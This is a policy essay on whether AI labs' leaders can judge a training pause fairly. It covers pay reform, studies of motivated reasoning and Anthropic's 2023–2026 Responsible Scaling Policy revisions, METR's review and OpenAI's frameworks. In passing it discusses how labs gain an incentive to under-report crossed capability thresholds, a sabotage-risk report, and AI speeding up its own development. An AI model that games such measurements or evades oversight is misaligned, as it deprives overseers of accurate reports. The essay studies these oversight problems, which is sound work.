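Evidence that changing bankers' pay makes banks less risky is mixed. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal studied 371 American bank holding companies and found that those whose chief executives held more debt-like pay relative to shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better in the financial crisis. However, banks that were already cautious may have been more likely to choose that kind of pay. Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna found signs that British banks became less risky after Britain regulated bankers'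 pay, but more of their chief executives left. When the European Union capped bonuses, banks raised fixed salaries to make up for it, and Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner found no reduction in risk-taking.

Some commentators doubted that pay had helped cause the financial crisis. As Bebchuk describes in *How to fix bankers' pay*, they reasoned that the executives lost their fortunes along with the shareholders, so they must have misjudged the risks. With Alma Cohen and Spamann, he replied that the top executives of the failed investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had already taken out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales since 2000. But Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that bank chief executives generally had not sold their shares ahead of the crisis and lost heavily in it, which suggests that many of them believed in what they were doing.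 If a lab leader is equally confident, changing their pay might achieve little.

Sepe and Whitehead argue in *Paying for Risk* that the reforms concentrated on executives and overlooked how competition for talent shapes other employees' pay. Labs face the same competition. If one lab offers deferred cash and its rival offers shares that might rise tenfold, the researchers most eager to scale will probably choose the rival. An industry-wide rule would prevent this, and Bebchuk's reasoning supports one. He would leave pay at most non-financial companies to shareholders and directors, but would have regulators control its structure at banks because a bank's failure hurts people outside it, as a frontier lab's failure could.

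### Pay that reflects harm to outsiders

Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion plans a training run with a 99% chance of adding $100 billion to its value and a 1% chance of causing an accident that bankrupts the lab and does $50 trillion of damage to everyone else. On average, shareholders gain $84 billion and outsiders lose $500 billion. Tying pay to the lab's bonds as well as its shares would hardly help, because lenders can lose only what they lent.

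The bonus formula would need a price for harm to outsiders. If the law required labs to insure against such harm, part of each bonus could fall as the lab's premium rose. But insurers limit how much they will pay, and after the worst disasters nobody would be left to collect a claim or recover a bonus.

Labs would therefore have to tie pay to how staff respond to warning signs. A lab might owe a researcher $2 million in five yearly instalments, which a pause would not affect. An outside evaluator could cancel instalments if the researcher hid a failed test or ignored an order to stop. Penalising every accident would tempt people to hide accidents, so anyone who reported a problem promptly should lose nothing.

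### Giving the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity. At the offer price, each founder's stake was worth about $19.9 billion, so each would keep about $4 billion. A pause that halved the share price would reduce that to about $2 billion, which would hardly change how they live. The pledge therefore weakens the purely selfish reason not to pause.

The founders would still have a charitable reason to avoid that fall, which would cut their planned donations from about $111 billion to $56 billion. A founder with great hopes for that money might mind this more than a personal loss, though one who puts AI risk above other causes might gladly accept smaller donations in return for a safer world.

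Anthropic's donation scheme for staff has a similar effect. Mint reports that people who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and the company will donate three times the amount they pledge. Someone with $10 million in vested shares who pledges half keeps $5 million, and charities receive $20 million including the match. If the match is also in shares, a halving of the share price costs the employee $2.5 million and the charities $10 million.

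The pledge does not reduce the founders' control of the company either. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the founders jointly direct a single share with 50.1% of the votes on many important matters. That share carries no right to profits, so they could give away all their wealth and keep the votes. They would also keep their status as leaders of a frontier lab. Donors on this scale usually have influence over the groups they fund, which may include groups that would otherwise criticise the lab. The pledge covers only the founders' wealth, although Amodei wrote in January that leaders of the AI boom should be willing to "give away both their wealth and their power", as Fore reports.

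On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026). The founders could make that promise more credible by handing the pledged shares to independent trustees now. If the trustees sold the shares on a fixed schedule and chose the recipients, the founders would have less influence over the donations, and each sale would reduce the amount of money that a pause could put at risk.

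## Attachment to the work and biased judgement

A founder who gave away every share would still have spent years on the work that a pause would stop. If attachment to that work distorts judgement, changing how a lab pays its leaders will not be enough to make them judge a pause fairly.

Attachment to the work can take at least three forms. A researcher may want to see whether the next model works. She may have spent years on it and want those years to have been worthwhile. Or she may gain money, rank or reputation if the work is judged safe to continue. A lab can remove the financial stake by paying people differently, and it can give the decision to someone who hasn't put in the effort. Curiosity is harder to deal with because it lasts until the result is known, which may be too late if the system is dangerous.

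Any of these can lead to *motivated reasoning*, which means judging evidence in the direction that suits one's interests or wishes, usually without noticing.

### Wanting to see the result

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the US laboratory at Los Alamos that built the first atomic bombs, gave a well-known description of scientific curiosity overriding caution. At a government hearing in April 1954 into whether he was a security risk, he said that when you see something "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and you argue about what to do with it only after it works. He said this was how it had gone with the atomic bomb.

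People usually quote the line without its context. In the hearing transcript, in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), Oppenheimer was explaining his views on the hydrogen bomb. A committee of scientists he chaired had unanimously advised against a crash programme to build one in October 1949. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The committee had essentially one design in mind, and nobody could be sure it would work. By early 1951 physicists knew much more, and he told the hearing that he could not easily imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known this in 1949. On this account, a better design would have weakened a moral objection.

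Oppenheimer also gave a more ordinary reason, a judgement about a rival that may have been sound. He said that with the later knowledge, the committee would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands. But he was defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to make his opposition sound conditional. He was also not sure that the other members would agree with him. The remark is one experienced insider's account of his own reasoning and does not establish how scientists in general behave.

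Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. When it became evident late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. The scientists at Los Alamos kept working after Germany surrendered the following May, and tested a bomb in July.

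In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes the reasons his colleagues gave him for staying. The most common was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and they thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test, the same order that Oppenheimer described. Others argued that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat says that all of these people were in a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

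Rotblat wrote this forty years later, and as the one person who left, he may not be the fairest judge of those who stayed. The argument about Japan was a serious reason to stay, whether or not it was also a convenient one. But Rotblat did not claim to be immune himself, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation. Security officers had insisted that he tell nobody at Los Alamos why he was going, so his colleagues did not hear the case for leaving from him.

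Researchers probably feel a similar pull to finish a large training run, because that is the surest way to find out what the model can do.

### Having put years into it

Psychologists use the term *escalation of commitment* for people putting more into a failing course of action, often because they chose it themselves. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested the idea on 240 business students in a role-play:

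1. Each student managed the finances of a struggling company and gave $10 million of research money to one of its two divisions.
2. The student then saw the next five years of results. Some learned that their division had recovered while the other declined, and the rest learned the opposite.
3. Finally, the student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

A comparison group made only the last decision, after a predecessor had made the first. Students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8% of the new $20 million (about $13 million) into that choice if they got bad news, and 46.0% (about $9 million) if they got good news.

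These percentages come from *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993). Armstrong and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect and failed. They gave 365 students similar decisions about advertising and product design, and in five of seven comparisons the difference went the other way. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) followed Staw's procedure much more closely, with 400 people recruited online. The table shows the share of the new money that people put into their own earlier choice.

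| Experiment | After bad news | After good news |
|---|---|---|
| Staw | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Armstrong and colleagues (average of seven comparisons) | 54.1% | 55.2% |
| Dhanda and colleagues | 42% | 57% |

So the famous result, that people give more to their own choice when it is failing, has not held up well. In the newest experiment, people did still give more to their own choice, but they did so after both bad and good news. After bad news, they gave $8.4 million to a division they had picked themselves and $7.0 million to one that a predecessor had picked. After good news, the figures were $11.5 million and $9.0 million. Even this preference is uncertain, because Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) tested 365 Polish speakers and found that it made no difference whether they or someone else had made the first choice. Their experiment left out a step in which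 Staw's students wrote down their reasons for that choice, and writing down reasons may help tie people to a decision.

The original experiment also gave the students too little information to know which division deserved the money, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, so it could not show that those who stuck with a failing division were wrong.

A lab differs from Staw's company because the training run that most needs stopping may be going extremely well. The model may be becoming more capable on schedule, and that capability may be the danger. The loyalty to successful choices that Dhanda and colleagues found therefore fits a lab better than the loyalty to failing ones that made Staw's study famous.

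Experiments with real money give somewhat firmer support. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2023), 51 people played 100 rounds of a card game based on poker. At each stage, players either paid to see another card or quit and kept their remaining points. In half the rounds, the computer had already placed the first bets. Players were more likely to continue after their own bets than after the computer's. The same happened in two further experiments, even when an algorithm had chosen the earlier bets optimally. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, also found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and lost money on it.

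But handing the decision to somebody else has its own risk. In the card game, people who had not placed the earlier bets were more likely to give up too soon on hands worth playing. An outsider reviewing training runs might similarly stop a safe one.

Some evidence from working organisations suggests that a handover helps. Schultze et al. (2012) cite bankers' adherence to bad loans as a case of escalation outside the laboratory. Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that the banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones in a working organisation.

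A lab might gain very little, however, by replacing the head of a training programme with a close colleague. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Brian Gunia, Niro Sivanathan and Adam Galinsky found that people who felt a psychological connection to the first decision-maker escalated that person's commitments too.

### Having a stake in one answer

There is stronger evidence that having a stake in a question distorts judgement. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy. They then tried to agree on a settlement, losing more money to legal costs the longer they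 took.

When students knew their roles before they read the file, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When students learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. People seem to have become biased largely while reading the evidence. If the same is true in a lab, it is too late to ask people to be impartial after they have read the test results with a launch in mind.

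In a later experiment, members of the same team found the gap again, at nearly $22,000, and tested ways to reduce it. Telling students about the bias did not help, because they expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves. Having students list the weaknesses in their own case did help. They ended up less than $5,000 apart, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. A lab could likewise make the team that wants to continue write out the best argument for stopping.

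The bias appears in people who negotiate for real as well as in students arguing mock lawsuits. Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own. On average, the districts the unions named paid teachers about $700 a year more than those the boards named.

Auditors, unlike litigants, are supposed to be impartial. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman had participants value a fictional company while playing its buyer, its seller, or an auditor working for one of them. Participants then gave private estimates and were paid more if these were accurate, so they no longer had a reason to please a client. Their private estimates still leaned towards the client's side, which suggests that they believed them. An earlier article by Bazerman,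 Loewenstein and Moore in Harvard Business Review described a similar experiment in which sellers' auditors gave private values 30% higher than buyers' auditors did. It also reported that 139 professional auditors were more likely to approve a company's accounts when they imagined that the company, rather than an outside investor, had hired them.

An auditing experiment by Ronald King (2002) had more encouraging results. Students played auditors who had to decide whether to trust a manager. They trusted too much after hearing the manager's flattering but unverifiable claims. This bias disappeared among auditors who belonged to a group with its own norms and social pressure to follow them. A profession can therefore protect its members' judgement to some extent. Safety evaluation at AI labs is a much younger profession than accounting, and most of an evaluator's colleagues work for the same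 employer.

Lab staff who assess their own company's models are in roughly the same position as these auditors. For example, the employees surveyed for Anthropic's February risk report might have been completely honest and still given estimates that leaned towards continuing.

### How denial can spread

People in a lab also affect what their colleagues can bear to believe. The economist Roland Bénabou modelled this in *Groupthink* (2013). People on a shared project receive a warning, and each can either accept it or ignore it. Those who ignore it waste effort on a project that is going badly, while those who accept it dread what is coming. How much they dread it depends on what everyone else does.

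In a simplified form, a person looks away when

*snh* > *m*

Here *n* is the number of colleagues who ignore the warning and carry on, *h* is the harm each of them will cause her, *s* is how strongly she feels future harm now, and *m* is what she loses by looking away. Suppose Farah works in a team of ten, with *s* and *h* equal to 1 and *m* equal to 5. If two colleagues ignore the warning, accepting it means dreading a loss of 2, which is less than *m*, so she accepts it. If eight ignore it, she would dread a loss of 8, which is more than *m*, so she looks away too. Her colleagues are in the same position, so the same warning can lead the whole team to either realism or denial, even if nobody does this sum consciously.

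Denial spreads in this way only when other people's denial does harm. If Farah's colleagues were persisting with a difficult project that was still worth finishing, their optimism would improve her prospects and make the truth easier for her to face. Leaders have the most influence, because a boss's mistakes usually affect a subordinate's future more than the other way around.

A researcher who believes that AI may cause a worldwide disaster cannot escape it by resigning, whereas an employee of a failing company can avoid much of the harm by selling their shares and finding another job. The danger is even more painful to face if rival labs seem certain to carry on, so competition could distort what people in a lab believe as well as what they choose to do.

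Bénabou's model is theoretical, and it fits poorly with how openly people in the labs talk about the danger. Hubinger and others have publicly given frightening estimates. Any denial among such people would have to be narrower. For example, they might believe that AI in general is dangerous but that their own lab's next model adds little to the danger. Shared norms could also keep a team quiet even if nobody felt dread.

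### Whether insiders believed what they sold

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Wall Street securitisation managers bundled home loans into investments that later collapsed. If they had known that house prices were about to fall, they could have protected their own money by selling their homes or waiting to buy. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, tests whether they did this by comparing the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level securitisation managers with those of 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property and 400 analysts who followed other industries.

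On average, the managers did not sell before the crash or become more cautious. Some groups bought especially aggressively in the last years of the boom, and their housing investments did worse than those of the comparison groups. They seem to have believed in the market they were helping to inflate.

The study does not show why the managers were optimistic about housing. Their jobs may have made them optimistic, or optimists may have chosen those jobs. Their home purchases are also imperfect evidence of their beliefs, because people buy homes to live in, and the sample left out the most senior executives, who may have known more. But the study much weakens the common defence that lab leaders can be trusted because they would share in any harm. A chief executive who stays at the company, keeps the shares and raises a family in the same world as everyone else is probably sincere, but many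 of these managers were probably sincere too and still misjudged the market.

### Why insiders' judgement still counts

Insiders know which tests were rushed, and they can often tell a harmless fault from a worrying one. A panel of outsiders would depend on insiders for nearly all its evidence.

Insiders also sometimes judge against their own interests. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, and the committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 included Oppenheimer and Fermi, who had spent years building the atomic bomb. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to a reader's comment under an essay by William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, Fermi and others kept rechecking the calculations until the day of the test. Attachment to the work did not stop them from looking for a fatal mistake. However, they had physics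 that could give them a fairly precise answer, and AI researchers have nothing comparable.

Outsiders have attachments too. A critic who has predicted disaster for ten years may be attached to that prediction. An evaluator may find it easier to raise money after finding a danger than after finding none. The public blames a regulator much more readily for an accident than for a medicine that arrives two years late. Choosing people from outside a lab therefore replaces one set of biases with another, and a useful panel would need members whose biases differ.

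None of these experiments or field studies is about AI labs. Most of the experiments used students who spent an hour or so on an invented problem for a few dollars. People at an AI lab have far more at stake, so they might take more care, or they might have stronger reasons to deceive themselves. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in a lab.

Even if the bias is as large in labs as in these experiments, builders can still respond well to obvious emergencies while judging close cases poorly. As an invented example, suppose a lab's rule is to stop a run when the chance of a serious flaw is above 10%, and its builders unknowingly reduce their estimates by a quarter. When a neutral reader would say 60%, they say 45% and still stop, but when the neutral reader would say 12%, they say 9% and continue.

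### A bad motive and a bad position

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years on teams that studied how to control very capable AI. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he discusses "high risk decisions", where one could reasonably argue that one of the options could lead to disaster. He thinks a company should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority it can for such a decision. At a minimum, it should involve people without a conflict of interest, and not leave the decision entirely to those with vast amounts of money or power at stake.

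Money aside, Saunders writes, people who have put much time and energy into building something and making it safe "can't be trusted to really ...". This includes safety researchers like Saunders himself. A safety team that says a model is still too dangerous may also be admitting that its own safeguards have failed.

Saunders's experience at OpenAI partly supports his view. When the company was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release a system at the highest level of risk. Saunders and several colleagues were thinking critically about the downside, and they argued for a promise not to release such systems unless the company could first reduce the danger. OpenAI adopted one. But Saunders later resigned, and he reports that many or all of the others who had spoken up also left, so the company lost their judgement.

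The experiments support a weaker claim than his. They show that builders are likely to lean towards continuing and may not notice that they are doing so. Builders may still be capable of criticism, since litigants became much less biased after listing the weaknesses in their own case. The evidence therefore justifies bringing in other people for the final decision, but not ignoring the builders.

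Lab leaders may hear this as an accusation of greed or dishonesty and answer that they are sincere. They may well be, but sincere people can still be biased. Even a judge everyone trusts steps aside from a lawsuit brought by her sister, though not from other cases, because no one can be sure of weighing the evidence fairly in a sibling's case.

A lab should respond to a leader's bad motive by removing what the leader stands to gain or by replacing the leader. If the leader is honest but too attached to the work to judge it well, the lab can keep them and give the decision to someone else, preferably someone it chose before the test results came in. For example, the chief scientist could explain to a panel what the model did, answer questions, and leave the room before the vote.

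## Promises to pause, written in advance

A lab can choose its stopping rule, as well as its judges, before the test results come in. It writes down which result would make it stop, while nobody yet knows which model will produce that result or how much money will depend on it. The lab hopes to avoid bias this way, like the students who read the Texas lawsuit file before learning their roles. Anthropic's staff and critics have both compared the idea to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

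With a written rule, staff also know which safeguards they need to finish and by when, and outsiders can compare what the company does with what it said it would do. But the company usually decides whether the trigger has occurred, and it can rewrite the rule.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous systems required stricter security and testing.

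Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of the company's models, or to delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the safety rules. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. It emphasized the commitment more when describing the policy to the British government. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

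Anthropic promised to write the safeguards for ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. It also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, but it dropped that promise in March 2025 because dangerous capabilities did not emerge in distinct groups.

The policy also had an escape clause. At first, as Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) widened the clause. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to admit how dangerous AI, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate. Almost nobody had expected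 the original emergency to happen, but the new condition would probably be met as soon as a careless rival caught up.

Meanwhile, the main promise was worded as firmly as ever. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the big rewrite, still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

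### What changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause until risks were acceptable. It also turned protection against theft by state-backed hackers, which it had been expected to achieve alone, into a recommendation to the industry. Its main stated reason for the changes was the danger of falling behind less careful rivals. The company kept the safeguards it already had in place.

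It also added two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company is going ahead despite them. If the explanation depends largely on what rivals are doing, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic intends to reach but does not treat as hard commitments.

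Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the April revision made clear that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit. Most of the difficulty was in defining the threshold for automated research, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up the building of better AI. In February the threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, reaching the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research, and to find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause.

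Doubling the rate here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, models gain by a factor of 9, so a year at double the rate has to bring a factor of 81 (9 × 9). In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the next month, described these changes but did not revise the policy further.

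Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which require a model past the automated-research threshold, or one coming soon:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

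Neither promise applies if a single careless rival is close behind, which is also when Anthropic has the most commercial reason to hurry. The company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises do not cover.

### Pressure on the measurement

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) describes first-hand how the old promise affected Anthropic. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of the policy. Under the old policy, a model that crossed the upper thresholds for AI research or for weapons of mass destruction would have needed protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could not build the protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting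 its models so much that it had the same effect as a pause.

Declaring that a threshold had been crossed could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he wishes it had not been in that position.

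He was well placed to know, and few employees volunteer that their company's safety findings were under such pressure, though the admission also supports the change he wanted. His assurance about the calls themselves is less reliable, because someone whose judgement had shifted slightly would probably still find it reasonable. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and wrote a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

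The incentive is easy to put in symbols. Suppose a lab has crossed its threshold. If it reports this, it must pause, at a net cost of *K*. If it keeps quiet, outsiders discover the truth with probability *d*, and the lab then pays a penalty *P* in fines, lost customers and departing staff. Keeping quiet costs *dP* on average, so the promise favours under-reporting when

*K* > *dP*

Dogwood, a hypothetical lab, has promised a pause that would cost it $12 billion. Because it measures its own models, it has only a 20% chance of being caught if it hides a result that should trigger the pause. Being caught would cost $30 billion, so hiding the result costs $6 billion on average, compared with $12 billion for reporting it. The table shows what happens when the terms change.

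| Dogwood's situation | *K* | *d* | *P* | *dP* | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It measures its own models | $12 billion | 20% | $30 billion | $6 billion | Under-report |
| An outsider measures them | $12 billion | 70% | $30 billion | $21 billion | Report |
| An outsider measures, but discovery costs little | $12 billion | 70% | $10 billion | $7 billion | Under-report |
| An outsider measures, but the promised pause is longer | $25 billion | 70% | $30 billion | $21 billion | Under-report |
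| It measures its own models, and the promised pause is short | $4 billion | 20% | $30 billion | $6 billion | Report |

With the original pause and penalty, outside measurement changes Dogwood's choice once the chance of discovery passes 40%, which is *K* divided by *P*. If the penalty is smaller than the cost of pausing, even certain discovery would not change that choice. The longer pause makes Dogwood's promise look stricter but less likely to lead to any pause.

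Dogwood knows that it has crossed the threshold, but real labs will seldom know whether they have. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other efforts, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone". Outsiders can hardly prove that a lab in this zone should have reported something, so both *d* and *P* are small. A lab could also fail to report without anyone lying, because people's sincere judgements can favour the side they work for. In the earlier experiment, the auditors who valued a company leaned towards their client even in their private estimates.

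### What an outside measurer found

Anthropic let outsiders check one of these judgements in 2026. In its August report, it said it did not believe its models had reached the automated-research threshold. It gave METR about 11 weeks, from mid-August, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

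Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one.) The true speed-up could have been 1.3 to 3 times. METR's data included three internal models more capable than any the public had seen, which made a large difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that somebody who looked only at released models could still have argued that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. An outside measurer without access to unreleased models would have done little to raise *d*.

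In its share prospectus, as amended on 2 November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, five days after METR's review, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this determination on its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones.

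This is very nearly the threshold that would have forced the pause Karnofsky feared. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 defined it the way Anthropic had previously interpreted its upper threshold for AI research. Anthropic therefore declared the threshold crossed less than nine months after removing the pause. The under-reporting model predicts this, because *K* had fallen sharply. But METR's work had raised *d* at about the same time, and the AI models had improved a lot since February, so it is unclear from the sequence which change mattered most. METR's finding also doesn't prove that Anthropic's August judgement was unreasonable. METR said only that an earlier crossing was plausible, and according to thezvi its own team had not expected AI to speed up the research so much.

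METR was also not fully independent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic chose to invite METR and could redact what METR published. The public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most convincing on the role of AI, so readers have to trust METR's account of much of it.

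### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Karnofsky says the original policy was meant mainly to push companies to build safeguards quickly, give regulators tested practices they could later require, and spread agreement about the risks, rather than to make one company stop. He thinks it worked best when the goal was difficult but possible. For example, Anthropic made its models harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons, which took sustained work from many teams with other priorities. But the security goals for the next level were so far out of reach that staff could either gamble on unlikely projects or make small improvements and hope for more time. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he would do faster if he were trying to beat his own record than if he were trying to beat the world record.

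He therefore prefers goals that Anthropic can reach, with embarrassment and bad performance reviews if it misses them. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, and has privately written some of them down, but he does not trust anyone to define them well enough in advance. He also doubts that a policy requiring a pause would make any frontier company slow down much.

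He explains how to get more safety work out of a company, but not when the company should pause, because a goal that staff can reach by next year may still fall well short of what is needed for the next model. Chris Painter of METR saw a related danger in the lack of clear thresholds, since the risk could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. On reflection, they saw three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and say so. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They valued the new reports, but objected that the company still set its own goals and judged its own progress. They also thought it could have promised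 more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for the most capable models.

Most of the critics are not asking Anthropic to bring back the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, considers it unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he complains that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment the company could not back out of. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not keep out state-backed hackers, a level of security he had told them was unachievable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reprints an exchange in which Anthropic's Evan Hubinger told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear".

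People made decisions because of such statements. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but agreed that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, which he called "pretty poor judgement".

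In February 2025, a year before Anthropic dropped the promise, Karnofsky began arguing for the change, so it was not a last-minute reaction to one model. But he was already looking ahead to thresholds that Anthropic might soon cross and requirements it could not meet. Thomas says that staff could read early discussion of a new approach from January 2025, while the public text still described a commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards.

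The critics seem right that Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense. It had told a government that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable feature, and having the right to amend the policy does not undo the impression this gave. Karnofsky may also be right that keeping the promise would have made the company's risk assessments less honest. Both problems arose because Anthropic made the promise before anyone had worked out what it would have to give up to keep it.

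### What other companies promise

OpenAI made an even larger promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Keeping this promise would take OpenAI out of the race, but the other project could continue with OpenAI's help. The promise is very hard to enforce, because OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI, and could lose most of its business by honouring the clause.

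In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI makes a more ordinary promise to halt further development of a model that reaches "critical" capability until it has worked out adequate safeguards. One critical threshold for AI self-improvement is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI therefore promises to halt at roughly a fivefold speed-up. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up, but reaching it seldom requires a halt.

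When OpenAI published the framework, it also said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

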